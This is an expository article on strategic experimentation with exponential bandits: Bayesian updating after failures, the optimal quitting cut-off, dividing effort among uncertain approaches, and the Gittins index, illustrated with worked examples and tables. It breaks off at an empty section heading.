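# Strategic experimentation with exponential breakthrough times: how effort is divided among approaches that may not work

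## The model: approaches that may not work, and what failure teaches

Strategic experimentation is the study, in game theory and economic theory, of people or firms who can put effort into something that may not work, who find out only by trying, and who can often watch others try. They have to decide how long to continue after repeated failures and how much of the trying to leave to others. Much of the theory builds on a small model called the exponential bandit.

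"Bandit" is slang for a slot machine. In the textbook bandit problem, which Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) recall in *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design*, a gambler faces several machines, or "arms", that may pay out at different rates, and learns about an arm only by pulling it. The gambler therefore faces a trade-off between exploration (pulling an arm to find out how good it is) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best so far). Bergemann and Välimäki (2008), in *Bandit Problems*, give this trade-off as the reason economists took up the problem. More generally, an arm is an approach, meaning any option that someone can put effort into.

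The version with exponential waiting times comes from Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*. In one of their examples, a health authority has an established drug with a known cure rate and a new drug that is either much better or little better than a placebo. Each patient given the new drug goes without the old one, and the longer the authority waits without seeing a cure, the more pessimistic it becomes about the new drug. For simplicity, they assume that a bad new drug never cures anybody, so a single cure shows that the drug is good. An oil company faces the same problem if it has an old, reliable field next to an unexplored site that is either rich or barren.

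### The ingredients

Time is continuous and measured in years. A player (anyone who makes decisions in the model) has one unit of effort per year and at each moment chooses the share k that goes into the uncertain approach. The remaining 1 - k goes into a safe alternative, which yields a known amount s per year at full effort, and the player learns nothing from it. For the health authority, k is the fraction of patients who get the new drug. "Effort" is a loose word for this, but here too, what goes to one option can't go to the other.

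The approach is either good or bad, and this never changes. A bad approach never produces a breakthrough. A good one produces breakthroughs at random, at a rate λ per unit of effort. If the player exerts effort at rate k on a good approach, the chance of a breakthrough in a short stretch of time dt is kλ·dt, however long the player has already waited. Statisticians call this Poisson arrival. If k is constant, the waiting time follows an exponential distribution with mean 1/(kλ), hence the model's name. The exponential can be derived by dividing K units of effort into n equal slices. On a good approach, each slice fails with probability of about 1 - λK/n, so all of them fail with probability of about (1 - λK/n)^n, which tends to exp(-λK) as n grows.

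A breakthrough pays a lump sum that averages h, so a good approach pays g = λh per year on average under full effort. Keller and colleagues assume 0 < s < g, which means that a player who knew whether an approach was good would prefer a good approach to the safe alternative, and the safe alternative to a bad approach. A payoff t years away has weight exp(-rt), where r is the discount rate.

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) analyzes a closely related model that ends with the first breakthrough, when the agent solves the problem and collects a single prize. When λ is known, learning before the first breakthrough is identical in the two models. After it, the player in the model with repeated breakthroughs knows that the approach is good and stays with it.

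As a running example, let λ = 1 a year, r = 0.25, g = 2, s = 1, and let p0, the player's initial belief that the approach is good, be 1/2. A good approach takes a year of full effort, on average, to yield a breakthrough worth 2. A payoff one year away is worth exp(-0.25), or about 78%, of the same payoff today. The stakes g/s are 2. The uncertain approach initially pays p0·g = 1 per year in expectation, the same as the safe alternative. A player who cared only about the present would therefore be indifferent at first, and would prefer the safe alternative after any effort without a breakthrough. A player who also cares about the future has a reason to continue for a while, because further effort yields information about the approach, and the stopping rule depends on how much that information is worth.

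### From failure to belief

Suppose the authority thinks the new drug is as likely to be good as bad, and runs one trial. A good drug succeeds in the trial with probability 0.1, and a bad drug never does. Out of 100 such situations, 50 involve a bad drug and all 50 trials fail, while 50 involve a good drug and 45 fail. So 45 of the 95 failures come from good drugs, and by Bayes' rule a failed trial lowers the belief that the drug is good from 50% to about 47%. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2025) uses this trial-by-trial version, in which a failure changes the belief from p to p(1 - λ)/(p(1 - λ) + 1 - p), where λ is a good drug's chance of success per trial.

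In continuous time, exp(-λK) takes the place of the 0.9. Let K be past effort, the total that has gone into the approach so far without success. The chance that K units of effort bring no breakthrough is

S(K) = 1 - p0 + p0·exp(-λK).

Wu calls this the survival probability. The part 1 - p0 covers the case of a bad approach, where failure is certain, and p0·exp(-λK) covers a good approach with bad luck. The belief after K units of failure is the share of the total that comes from good approaches:

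p(K) = p0·exp(-λK)/S(K).

It is often easier to work with odds, meaning the probability that the approach is good divided by the probability that it is bad. S(K) cancels, and what remains is

p(K)/(1 - p(K)) = [p0/(1 - p0)]·exp(-λK).

Each unit of failed effort multiplies the odds that the approach works by exp(-λ), whatever they were before. With λ = 1, that factor is about 0.37. Keller and colleagues show that the failed effort needed to reach a given belief is the fall in the logarithm of the odds, divided by λ. In the running example, lowering the belief from 1/2 to 1/10 lowers the odds from 1 to 1/9, which takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units of effort. Another 2.2 units bring the belief to 1/82. The belief never reaches zero, so anyone who gives up for good may be abandoning an approach that works.

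| Past effort K | Survival probability S(K) | Odds | Belief p(K) | Breakthrough hazard λp(K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.684 | 0.368 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.568 | 0.135 | 0.119 | 0.119 |

The last column shows the breakthrough hazard, which is the current chance of a breakthrough per unit of effort, given that none has come yet. It equals -S'(K)/S(K) = λp(K). In the running example λ = 1, so the belief and the hazard are equal. With λ = 3 the hazard would be three times the belief.

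The hazard falls only because good approaches leave the pool as they succeed. Each good approach still yields breakthroughs at a constant rate. Suppose 500 of 1,000 oil sites are good, and each site gets one unit of effort. About 316 of the good sites strike oil, which leaves 684 sites, only 184 of them good. Another unit of effort at each remaining site brings about 116 more strikes. That is about 63% of the remaining good sites, the same share as in the first round, but there were far fewer good sites left. The same arithmetic applies to a player with a single site, who can't see the pool.

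On average, effort leaves confidence unchanged. With probability 0.316 the first unit of effort raises the belief from 1/2 to 1, and with probability 0.684 it lowers the belief to 0.269, so the average is still 1/2. If it were not, the player could foresee a change of mind and should already have made it. The belief usually falls gradually as effort fails, but the rarer successes raise it to 1 at once.

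### Why past effort is all that matters

These formulas depend on the total effort K, but not on when the effort took place. Half effort for two years, full effort for one year, and a year of full effort interrupted by a ten-year break all give K = 1 and leave the player with the same belief. This is because the breakthrough rate per unit of effort on a good approach is constant, however much effort has already gone into it, so an early hour of work is as informative as a late one. Timing still matters for payoffs, because the player discounts future payoffs.

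It also doesn't matter who did the work. Keller and colleagues give all players approaches of the same type, all good or all bad, and let everybody see everybody's efforts and results. The players therefore all hold the same belief, and the past effort that counts is the sum over all players. Breakthroughs arrive independently, so one player may have one before another does. The intensity of experimentation is the total effort going into the uncertain approach at a given moment, and the amount of experimentation is the total over the whole period. Without a breakthrough, the amount depends only on the starting belief and the belief at which everybody stops, however fast they got there.

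Wu relies even more on past effort. Wu's model has many approaches and an uncertain rate λ, so beliefs about different approaches become interdependent and hard to track. The effort spent on each approach is still enough to recover every belief by Bayes' rule, so Wu describes the agent's situation by the list of these efforts.

How far this carries over to real projects depends on a few assumptions. One is that everyone can see all the results. In the version that Renault and colleagues study, players see what others do but not how it turns out, so a player who sees a rival persist has to guess whether the rival has had a success or is still trying. Players' beliefs then diverge. Another assumption is that a lack of news makes players less confident in an approach, which is a modelling choice. Hörner and Skrzypacz compare the model with the opposite case, where a bad approach causes costly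 breakdowns at random times and a good one never does. There, players become more confident as long as nothing happens. An approach to building a reactor might fit the breakdown model better.

### What counts as an equilibrium

With several players, each one's best choice depends on what the others choose, so analyzing the game requires a notion of a stable outcome. The basic one is the Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan for what to do in every situation that might come up. A Nash equilibrium can include threats that nobody would want to carry out, so game theorists usually also require subgame perfection, which means the plans must be in equilibrium after every possible history of play, including histories that the plans would never produce.

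A Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which every strategy is Markov. *Markov Perfect Equilibrium* (Maskin and Tirole, 2001) formally defines a Markov strategy as one that depends only on past events that still matter for payoffs. In the exponential model, that means it depends only on the common belief because, as Keller and colleagues point out, others' actions affect a player's payoff only by changing beliefs. "Put everything into the new drug while the belief is above 0.3, and nothing below that" is therefore a Markov strategy. "Keep going for as long as the neighbouring authority does its share" is not, since it can require different effort after two histories that lead to the same belief.

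Maskin and Tirole defend the restriction to Markov strategies partly on the practical ground that it reduces the number of equilibria, which tends to be very large in dynamic games. In the two-player game of Renault and colleagues, for example, when results are public and the players start out hopeful enough to experiment at all, there is one symmetric Markov equilibrium but a continuum of subgame-perfect payoffs. Maskin and Tirole also argue that Markov strategies are the simplest behaviour consistent with rationality, and that they respect the principle that bygones are bygones.

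The game theorist Ariel Rubinstein, whom Maskin and Tirole quote, objected to assumptions like this one in bargaining models. If somebody has demanded 60% of the pie seventeen times in a row, he argued, it is strange to suppose that the other side still expects a demand of 50%. Maskin and Tirole reply that the example describes players who are unsure of each other's preferences, which calls for a different equilibrium concept. That reply also works for the exponential model, where preferences are common knowledge. But the restriction rules out conditional cooperation by assumption, and some of the inefficiency in the standard results, such as free-riding on other players' effort, depends on it.

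### Where the model came from

This line of research starts with Rothschild (1974), *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, which studies a seller who does not know the demand for a product and can learn about it only by charging different prices. As Loginova and Taylor (2006) explain in *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers*, Rothschild showed that the seller often faces a form of two-armed bandit problem. The best policy includes some experimenting with prices, but because each experiment has an opportunity cost, it may stop before the seller fully learns the demand. A perfectly rational seller can therefore settle permanently on the wrong price. The same thing can happen in the exponential model, where a good approach may be abandoned.

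Rothschild's learner observes one of two outcomes at each step. Presman's *Poisson version of the two-armed bandit problem with discounting* (1990) instead uses continuous time and random arrivals, for a single decision-maker. The paper appeared in a Russian probability journal, and economists seem to have made little use of it for some years.

Bolton and Harris (1999), in *Strategic Experimentation*, extended the problem to several players. When players can learn from each other's trials, information is a public good, and each is tempted to leave the experimenting to others. But the prospect of others experimenting later can also make it worthwhile to experiment more now. Payoffs in their model follow a Brownian motion, a continuous random jitter around an average that is higher when the approach is good, so good and bad news both arrive all the time. The mathematics is hard enough that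 they considered only symmetric equilibria, where everyone uses the same strategy.

Keller and colleagues made the model much easier to solve by replacing continuous noise with rare, conclusive breakthroughs. Hörner and Skrzypacz explain that until a breakthrough arrives, the players' belief follows a path they can all calculate in advance. Afterwards there is nothing left to learn, so each player knows what to do. Researchers can therefore derive closed-form value functions and asymmetric equilibria, in which players take different roles. But the model assumes that a single breakthrough settles for everyone at once whether an approach works, which rarely happens with real drugs or real research. By December 2025 Renault and colleagues were calling this the "workhorse model" of the field.

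## When to give up on a single approach

A lone player with one uncertain approach and one safe alternative must decide how low the belief p can fall before quitting. If only the present mattered, the player would quit at p = s/g, where the expected payoff gp equals s. Keller and colleagues call this the myopic cut-off. In the running example it is 1/2, the starting belief, but a player who cares about the future should continue until the belief falls to 1/6.

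### The cost and the return of a little more effort

The value u(p) is the average yearly payoff, with later years counting for less, that a player with belief p can expect from acting as well as possible from now on. A player who will use the safe alternative forever has u = s, and one who knows that the approach is good has u = g.

Suppose the player puts a share k of effort into the approach for a short time dt. The player collects the current payoff, and with probability kλp·dt a breakthrough arrives and the value jumps to g. If none arrives, the belief slips by kλp(1 - p)·dt, and the value slips by that amount times u'(p), the slope of u at p. Adding these up, discounting the future and choosing the best k gives the Bellman equation, the standard tool for decisions that unfold over time. Keller and colleagues derive it for a group of players, and for one player it reads

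u(p) = s + max k·[b(p) - c(p)], with k between 0 and 1,

c(p) = s - gp,

b(p) = λp[g - u(p)]/r - λp(1 - p)u'(p)/r.

The opportunity cost c(p) is the income per year that the player gives up by not using the safe alternative. It is negative above the myopic cut-off, where effort is expected to earn more than the safe alternative and also informs the player. The return b(p) has two parts. The first, λp[g - u(p)]/r, is the expected gain from a breakthrough. Breakthroughs arrive at rate λp, each raises the value from u(p) to g, and dividing by r converts a permanent gain per year into its present value. The second part, which is subtracted, is the loss from growing pessimism, because effort that brings no breakthrough lowers the player's belief and value.

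Neither the return b(p) nor the cost c(p) depends on the effort k, so the player should work at full effort when the return exceeds the cost and not at all when it falls short. Partial effort never beats the better of these two choices. Quitting is permanent because the safe alternative provides no new information, so the belief doesn't change.

### Finding the cut-off

While the player works at full effort, the Bellman equation is a differential equation with the solutions

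V(p) = gp + C(1 - p)Ω(p)^μ, where Ω(p) = (1 - p)/p and μ = r/λ.

Ω(p) is the odds that the approach is bad, the inverse of the odds used earlier, and μ is the ratio of the player's impatience to the speed of breakthroughs, which is 0.25 in the running example. The first term, gp, is what the player would get by never quitting, and the second is the value of being free to quit. The constant C depends on the belief at which the player stops.

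Two conditions determine both C and the cut-off, written p₁* because one player is deciding. Value matching requires V(p₁*) = s, because the player is about to switch to the safe alternative and the value can't jump while the belief moves gradually. Smooth pasting requires V'(p₁*) = 0, so that the curve meets the flat line at s without a kink. The slope can't be negative there, as Hörner and Skrzypacz note, because the value just above the cut-off would be less than s, which the player can always secure. If the slope were positive, the pessimism term would understate the return for a player about to quit, who will get s whatever the belief does next. That player would gain from a little more effort, so the stopping point would be too early.

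With u = s and u' = 0, the return equals the cost when

λp(g - s)/r = s - gp,

and solving for p gives

p₁* = μs/((μ + 1)(g - s) + μs).

In the running example, the cutoff belief is 0.25/1.5 = 1/6. At that belief, the player gives up 1 - 2/6 = 2/3 per year by working on the approach. Breakthroughs arrive at a rate of 1/6 per year, and each would bring an extra 1 per year forever, worth 1/0.25 = 4 today. The expected gain is therefore 4/6 per year, which is also 2/3.

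The value function above the cut-off is then

V(p) = gp + (s - gp₁*)·[(1 - p)/(1 - p₁*)]·[Ω(p)/Ω(p₁*)]^μ,

and below it the value is s. At the starting belief of 1/2, V is about 1.267, whereas both never trying the approach and never abandoning it yield 1.

### One last trial

A simpler argument, which Renault and colleagues use in their trial-by-trial version, gives the same answer. At the cut-off, the player must be indifferent between quitting now and quitting after one more trial.

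If a single trial isn't worth making on its own, it isn't worth making as the start of a series either. The last trial of any such series would take place at a lower belief, where success is less likely and the expected loss is larger. The player should therefore drop that trial, then the one before it, and so on until none is left. The argument depends on failure lowering the belief. It doesn't work in the breakdown model, where an early trial can be worthwhile because it can make later ones attractive.

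Let q be a good approach's chance of success per trial and δ the weight of a payoff one trial later, and let s and g now be payoffs per trial. The last trial costs s - gp. With probability pq it succeeds and adds g - s to every later trial, which is worth δ(g - s)/(1 - δ) today. Setting the cost equal to the expected gain gives

p/(1 - p) = (1 - δ)s/([1 - δ(1 - q)](g - s)).

With monthly trials in the running example, δ is about 0.979 and q about 0.080. The cut-off is then about 0.172, and the player quits after 19 failures. As the trials get shorter, the formula approaches the continuous-time cut-off, which looks simplest in the form of odds:

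p₁*/(1 - p₁*) = [r/(r + λ)]·[s/(g - s)].

### What the information is worth

The last factor in that formula, s/(g - s), is the odds at the myopic cut-off. Looking ahead multiplies those odds by r/(r + λ). In the running example this multiplier is 1/5, so the cut-off falls from even odds to odds of one to five.

Once a risky project's current expected payoff falls below the safe project's, the only reason to keep working on it is the information that work produces. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (2024) shows this by letting an agent learn about the risky project without working on it. If working on the project adds nothing to what the agent learns, the agent follows the myopic rule and works on it only when its current expected payoff is higher than the safe project's. If work does produce extra information, the agent may continue when it is less confident that the project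 is good, accepting a short-term loss to get that information.

At the start of the running example, the player gets 1.267 per year, while someone who could learn nothing would get 1 from either option. The information is therefore worth 0.267 per year, or 0.267/0.25 over the whole future, which is a little more than one year of the safe payoff. All of this gain comes from acting on what the player learns, by staying for good after a breakthrough and leaving after enough failure. *Bandit problems with Levy processes* (2014) derives the same split between a payoff without information and an option value for a broad class of random payoffs, which covers both the exponential model and the continuous noise of Bolton and Harris.

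### How long to try, and what gets missed

The amount of experimentation before quitting follows from the earlier rule for the failed effort needed to reach a given belief:

K = [ln Ω(p₁*) - ln Ω(p0)]/λ.

In the running example, Ω rises from 1 to 5, so the player works for ln 5 ≈ 1.61 years. A player whose initial belief is below the cut-off never starts.

Putting this K into exp(-λK), the chance that a good approach yields nothing, gives

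chance of abandoning a good approach = Ω(p0)/Ω(p₁*).

In the example, the player abandons one in five good approaches without discovering that they are good. Half of all approaches are good, so the player abandons a good one in 10% of all cases and a bad one in 50%. One in six abandoned approaches is therefore good, as it must be, since the player quits when the belief that the approach is good falls to 1/6.

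Another way to find the best stopping point is to compare complete plans. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2012), whose paper has the same title as that of Renault and colleagues, do this in discrete time for two cooperating players, computing the payoff from stopping after a set number of failures. For one player in continuous time, who plans to work for T years and then quit if nothing has happened, the average payoff per year is

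p0·[g - (g - s)·exp(-(r + λ)T)] + (1 - p0)·s·exp(-rT).

The first part covers a good approach, where the player loses g - s from year T onwards if no breakthrough has come by then. The second part covers a bad approach, which pays nothing until the player gives up. With the numbers of the running example:

| Years before quitting | Belief on quitting | Average payoff per year | Chance of abandoning a good approach |
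|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 1.246 | 0.368 |
| 1.61 | 0.167 | 1.267 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 1.262 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 1.224 | 0.050 |

The payoff changes little near the best quitting time. Quitting at two years lowers it by less than half a percent compared with the best plan, and quitting at one year lowers it by under 2%. But the chance of missing a good approach changes a great deal over the same range, so two players with the same beliefs and nearly the same payoffs can differ widely in how often they miss one.

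### Patience, speed and stakes

In the cut-off formula, the factor r/(r + λ) depends on the player's impatience and the speed of breakthroughs, while s/(g - s) depends only on the stakes g/s. The next table changes one number of the running example at a time, always starting from a belief of 1/2.

| Change | Myopic cut-off | Cut-off p₁* | Years before quitting | Chance of abandoning a good approach |
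|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.167 | 1.61 | 0.200 |
| r = 1 (less patient) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.69 | 0.500 |
| r = 0.05 (more patient) | 0.500 | 0.045 | 3.04 | 0.048 |
| λ = 3, g still 2 (faster) | 0.500 | 0.071 | 0.85 | 0.077 |
| g = 5 (higher stakes) | 0.200 | 0.048 | 3.00 | 0.050 |

Impatience raises the cut-off because the cost of a trial comes now and most of the gain comes later. Slow breakthroughs also raise it because each month of work reveals less. Both effects extend beyond this model. *Bandit problems with Levy processes* finds that a higher discount rate or less informative signals raise the cut-off and lower the player's payoff.

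Faster breakthroughs can shorten the attempt. With λ = 3 the player is willing to go to a much lower belief than before, yet quits in about half the time, because a lack of success is much stronger evidence against an approach that would have succeeded quickly if it were good. (This holds g fixed, so the faster breakthroughs are smaller. If each one still paid 2, g would rise to 6 and the cut-off would fall further.) Speed also affects whether the player tries a doubtful approach at all. If the initial belief is 1/4 and the other numbers stay the same, the player starts only if r/(r + λ) is below 1/3. This requires λ > 0.5, so the player never tries an approach that would take more than two years on average to yield a breakthrough even if it were good.

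Higher stakes lengthen the attempt by delaying the myopic cut-off. After that cut-off, the player always puts in another ln(1 + λ/r)/λ units of effort, whatever g and s are. In the running example that is 1.61 years. When g rises to 5, the player first works for 1.39 years while the approach still has the higher expected immediate payoff, then accepts a lower one for the same 1.61 years in order to learn whether the approach works.

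*Learning When to Quit* (Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino, 2025) estimates a stopping problem of this kind from real projects. It uses data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary organization that develops protocols for internet infrastructure, to model how authors decide whether to continue or abandon a line of research. The key parameters measure how fast authors learn whether their project will become a standard, which is the role of λ here. The paper also simulates a research subsidy and a publication prize. In the one-player model, a subsidy for effort lowers the opportunity cost and a prize for success raises the gain from a breakthrough, so either would lower the cut-off.

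### Why good approaches stay undiscovered

Quitting a good approach, which Keller and colleagues call a "mistake", is a mistake only in hindsight. Suppose the owner applies the optimal rule to each of the 1,000 oil sites from before, 500 of which are good. After 1.61 years of work on every site, the owner has struck oil at 400 of the good ones. Of the 600 sites without a strike, 100 are good, but the owner can't tell which. Another month of drilling at all 600 would find oil at about eight more. Each find is worth 4, so together they would be worth about 31 after a month's discounting. The month would cost about 33 in lost income from the safe alternative, even after counting the oil it yields. The owner is therefore right to stop, even if somebody later strikes oil at one of the 100 good sites.

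The loss depends on discounting. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists as a "myth" the claim that the Gittins index, a rule for choosing among several uncertain approaches, leads to incomplete learning. The rule can do so when the player discounts the future, but Kelly proved in 1981 that it leads to complete learning without discounting. Similarly, in the exponential model, the cut-off and the chance of abandoning a good approach both approach zero as the discount rate r does. This takes modest extra work. At r = 0.01, the player in the running example would quit after about 4.6 years and would miss a good approach only once in 101 times.

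*Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) asks, for a larger class of problems, whether patience eliminates the loss in every possible case or only on average. With many possible payoff distributions, a player can do well on average but badly in cases that the initial belief treated as very unlikely. This can't happen in the exponential model, which has just two cases, both with a fixed positive probability. Fudenberg and He prove that the loss relative to a fully informed player vanishes in every case as patience grows, provided that the initial belief spreads its weight widely enough over the possibilities. They also construct an initial belief with a lump of probability on a single possibility, under which every optimal policy sticks with an inferior option for ever in one of the cases.

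## Dividing effort among independent approaches

A player with more than one uncertain approach has to decide how to divide effort among them, as well as when to stop. Suppose a laboratory wants a vaccine and has a few candidate designs, each of which is good or bad independently of the others. The laboratory has one unit of effort per year to divide among the designs, and the first breakthrough ends the search. Assume for now that there is no safe alternative and that the laboratory wants to succeed as early as possible. The best plan is always to work on the approach with the highest breakthrough hazard λp, and to share effort among approaches that tie for the highest.

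### Why the highest hazard comes first

Let K_i be past effort on approach i and S_i(K_i) its survival probability. Because the approaches are independent, the chance that none has produced a breakthrough is the product of the survival probabilities. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. With H_i(K) = -ln S_i(K), called the cumulative hazard, the chance of success by date t is

1 - exp(-[H_1(K_1) + ... + H_n(K_n)]), where K_1 + ... + K_n = t.

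The best plan for date t therefore maximizes the sum of the cumulative hazards H_i. The slope of H_i is the breakthrough hazard λ_i·p_i(K_i), which falls as effort accumulates without a breakthrough. H_i is thus concave, so each extra hour on an approach adds less to H_i than the hour before.

The proof compares the rule with any other division of the same t years. Let K_i be the effort spent on approach i by date t under the rule, let L_i be the effort spent on it under the other plan, and let h be the highest hazard at date t under the rule (not the lump sum h of the basic model). Every approach the player has worked on has hazard h, because the player starts a new approach only when the hazards of the old ones have fallen to its level. Every untouched approach has a hazard of h or less.

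A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangent lines, so

H_i(L_i) ≤ H_i(K_i) + λ_i·p_i(K_i)·(L_i - K_i).

For an approach already worked on, the last term equals h(L_i - K_i). For an untouched one, K_i is zero and L_i can't be negative, so the last term is at most h(L_i - K_i). Summed over all approaches, the other plan's total exceeds the rule's by at most h times the difference in total effort. That difference is zero, so no other plan gives a better chance of success by date t.

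Under the rule, the total effort spent on each approach never falls as the date t gets later, so a single plan gives the best possible chance of success by every date. A laboratory should therefore follow the same plan whether or not it has a deadline. Its patience doesn't matter either, because the expected discounted value of a prize of 1 is a weighted average of the chances of success by each date, with weights r·exp(-rt), and the rule maximises every one of those chances. With more staff, the laboratory would go through the same sequence of efforts faster.

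A player who divides effort among independent approaches never has to give up a better prospect today to learn something, unlike a player with a safe alternative. A breakthrough ends the search, and a failure on one approach gives no information about the others.

The rule works only when hazards fall. Suppose one design requires exactly a year of groundwork and then is certain to succeed. Its hazard is zero at the start, so the rule would never assign effort to it, although it is the best choice for anyone who can wait a year. It is the worst choice for someone who needs a result in six months, so no single plan is best for every deadline.

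### Two approaches with equal rates

Let both approaches have λ = 1, with initial beliefs of 0.6 and 0.4. The hazards equal the beliefs, so the player works only on the first approach until the belief in it falls to 0.4. This lowers the odds from 1.5 to 0.667, a factor of 2.25, and takes ln 2.25 ≈ 0.81 years. From then on, the two are equally promising and the player gives half the effort to each, so the total effort spent on the first approach stays 0.81 years ahead of the total spent on the second.

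| Plan | Success within 1 year | Within 2 years | Within 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest hazard first | 0.381 | 0.551 | 0.691 |
| Only the first approach | 0.379 | 0.519 | 0.589 |
| Equal split from the start | 0.356 | 0.536 | 0.685 |

The differences are modest. Concentrating on the favourite barely lowers the chance of success in the first year but lowers it a good deal by the fourth, since a player who never tries the second approach can't succeed more than 60% of the time. Splitting effort equally does worst early on but nearly catches up later.

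A player who can only do one thing at a time would have to alternate at a tie, in ever shorter turns. *Queuing for Inference* (2026) describes the same situation for a computer that serves several jobs whose chance of finishing falls the longer they run. When two such jobs tie, any work on one lowers its priority below the other's, so following the rule exactly takes infinitely many switches. The classical model, where switching is free, treats this as sharing the machine between the jobs. If each switch takes time, the tied jobs never finish. A laboratory that loses a week whenever it changes designs should therefore work in longer blocks than the rule prescribes.

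### Unequal rates: the slower approach gets more

When approaches have different breakthrough rates λ, the player still equalises their hazards (λ times the belief that the approach is good), not beliefs or efforts. The player works on an approach with λ = 3 and a belief of 0.3, whose hazard is 0.9, before one with λ = 1 and a belief of 0.8, whose hazard is 0.8. Wu notes that the player also equalises hazards when approaches differ in their initial chance of being good.

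How the player shares effort at a tie follows from how fast each hazard falls. One unit of failed effort lowers the belief p_i at rate λ_i·p_i(1 - p_i), so it lowers the hazard λ_i·p_i at rate

λ_i·λ_i·p_i(1 - p_i) = h(λ_i - h),

since λ_i·p_i = h at the tie. If approach i receives a share k_i of the effort, its hazard falls by k_i·h(λ_i - h) per year. The hazards stay equal only if this product is the same for every tied approach, so

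k_i is proportional to 1/(λ_i - h).

With rates 1 and 2 and a common hazard of 0.5, the weights are 1/0.5 = 2 and 1/1.5 = 0.667, so the slower approach gets three quarters of the effort and the faster one gets a quarter.

The slow approach gets more of the effort because an hour of failure on the fast approach is stronger evidence against it. The fast approach's hazard therefore falls faster per hour of work, and it needs less work to keep the two hazards equal. At a common hazard of 0.5, the player believes that the slow approach is good with probability 0.5 and the fast one with probability 0.25. At a common hazard of 0.25, the slow approach gets 70% of the effort and the fast one 30%. As the common hazard falls towards zero, the shares approach two thirds and one third, in proportion to 1/λ_i.

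### The Gittins index

The highest-hazard rule fits a search for one prize. When an oil company can keep earning from a good site, what it learns today affects its earnings for years, and the current hazard doesn't capture that.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, use a small puzzle to show how looking only one step ahead can mislead. A player holds an offer of 10 and may open either or both of two boxes at a cost of 1 each, keeping only the largest of the offer and any prizes found. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening box 2 first, and box 1 only if box 2 is empty, leaves the player with 11.4 on average after costs. The reverse order gives 11.3, even though opening box 1 alone gains 1 on average over the offer and opening box 2 alone gains only 0.6.

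Their solution finds, for each box separately, the guaranteed prize at which opening the box stops being worthwhile. For box 1 this is 12, because (14 - 12)/2 just equals the cost of opening it. For box 2 it is 13, because (18 - 13)/5 does too. The player should open the box with the higher number first, as long as it exceeds the best prize in hand. The loss from looking only one step ahead is small in this example, but Scully and Terenin report that it can be arbitrarily large in others.

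The same idea gives a number to any uncertain approach, which is its Gittins index, after the mathematician John Gittins. In continuous time it is

G = the largest possible value of E[discounted payoffs until stopping]/E[discounted time until stopping],

where E means the expected value and the player may choose any rule for when to stop, including rules that depend on what happens. G is the best average payoff per year that the approach can offer over a stretch of the player's choosing. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) gives an equivalent definition: the charge for using the approach at which the player is indifferent between withdrawing at once and playing on.

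Gittins and Jones proved in 1974 that a player with several approaches should always work on the one with the largest index. *Optimal Sequential Exploration* (2022) stresses that this greatly simplifies the calculation, because each index depends on only one approach. With ten approaches and a hundred possible beliefs about each, solving the problem directly would mean covering 100^10 combinations. Computing the indices means solving ten separate problems with a hundred beliefs each. Many people had thought the problem hopeless. Scully and Terenin repeat Peter Whittle's story about an eminent colleague who, when told of the solution, replied that the problem "is not of such a nature that it can be solved".

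The theorem has a fairly short proof. Suppose an owner charges the player a yearly fee for working on each approach, equal to its index at the start, and lowers the fee whenever bad news would otherwise make the player quit. The fee then equals the lowest index the approach has had so far. The player can at best break even on each approach, so no plan earns more on average than it pays in fees. Because each approach's fee never rises and doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere, the discounted total of fees is largest when the player always pays the highest current fee first. The index rule does this, and it also breaks even, because the player never leaves an approach whose index has risen above its fee. So the index rule earns as much on average as any plan could.

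The Gittins index theorem requires that payoffs be discounted at a constant rate over an unlimited future, that switching be free, and that work on one approach reveal nothing about another. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (2023) relaxes the last condition to conditional independence. The theorem still does not apply when an unknown difficulty affects all approaches, or when exactly one approach is good, as in Klein's *Strategic Learning in Teams* (2010), where failure on one raises confidence in the other.

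### The index of an approach that keeps paying

For an approach in the exponential model, the best stopping rule in the definition is to work for an instant dt, leave at once if nothing happens, and stay for ever after a breakthrough. The expected payoff is gp·dt from the instant itself plus λp·dt·(g/r) from the chance of a permanent income g. The expected discounted time is dt plus λp·dt·(1/r). Dividing the first by the second gives

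G(p) = (r + λ)gp/(r + λp).

The one-player cut-off gives the same formula for the index G(p). A player at the cut-off is indifferent between the approach and a safe payoff s, so s is the index at that belief. Solving the cut-off condition λp(g - s)/r = s - gp for s therefore gives G(p). In the running example (λ = 1, r = 0.25, g = 2), the index is about 1.67 at a belief of 1/2 and exactly 1, the safe payoff, at the cut-off of 1/6.

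A safe alternative is an approach whose index is always s, so the player drops each uncertain approach at the same belief as if it were the only one. If the two approaches with beliefs 0.6 and 0.4 keep producing payoffs as in the running example, the player works on the first for 0.81 years, splits effort equally between them for another 2.41 years until both beliefs reach 1/6, and then switches to the safe alternative. The total of 3.22 years is the sum of what the player would have spent on each approach alone.

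For a search that ends with a single prize of 1, Wu derives the index rλp/(r + λp). The index depends on the approach only through the hazard λp and increases with it, so the Gittins rule and the highest-hazard rule coincide. The two rules can differ when approaches keep paying after the first breakthrough. Suppose r = 0.25 and every breakthrough pays 2. One approach has λ = 1 and p = 0.5, and another has λ = 2 and p = 0.25. Both have hazard 0.5 and currently pay 1 a year on average. In a search for a single prize, the player would be indifferent between them. With repeated payoffs, the first has index 1.67 and the second has index 3, because a breakthrough would show that the second pays 4 a year on average, while the first would pay only 2.

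### When a new approach costs money

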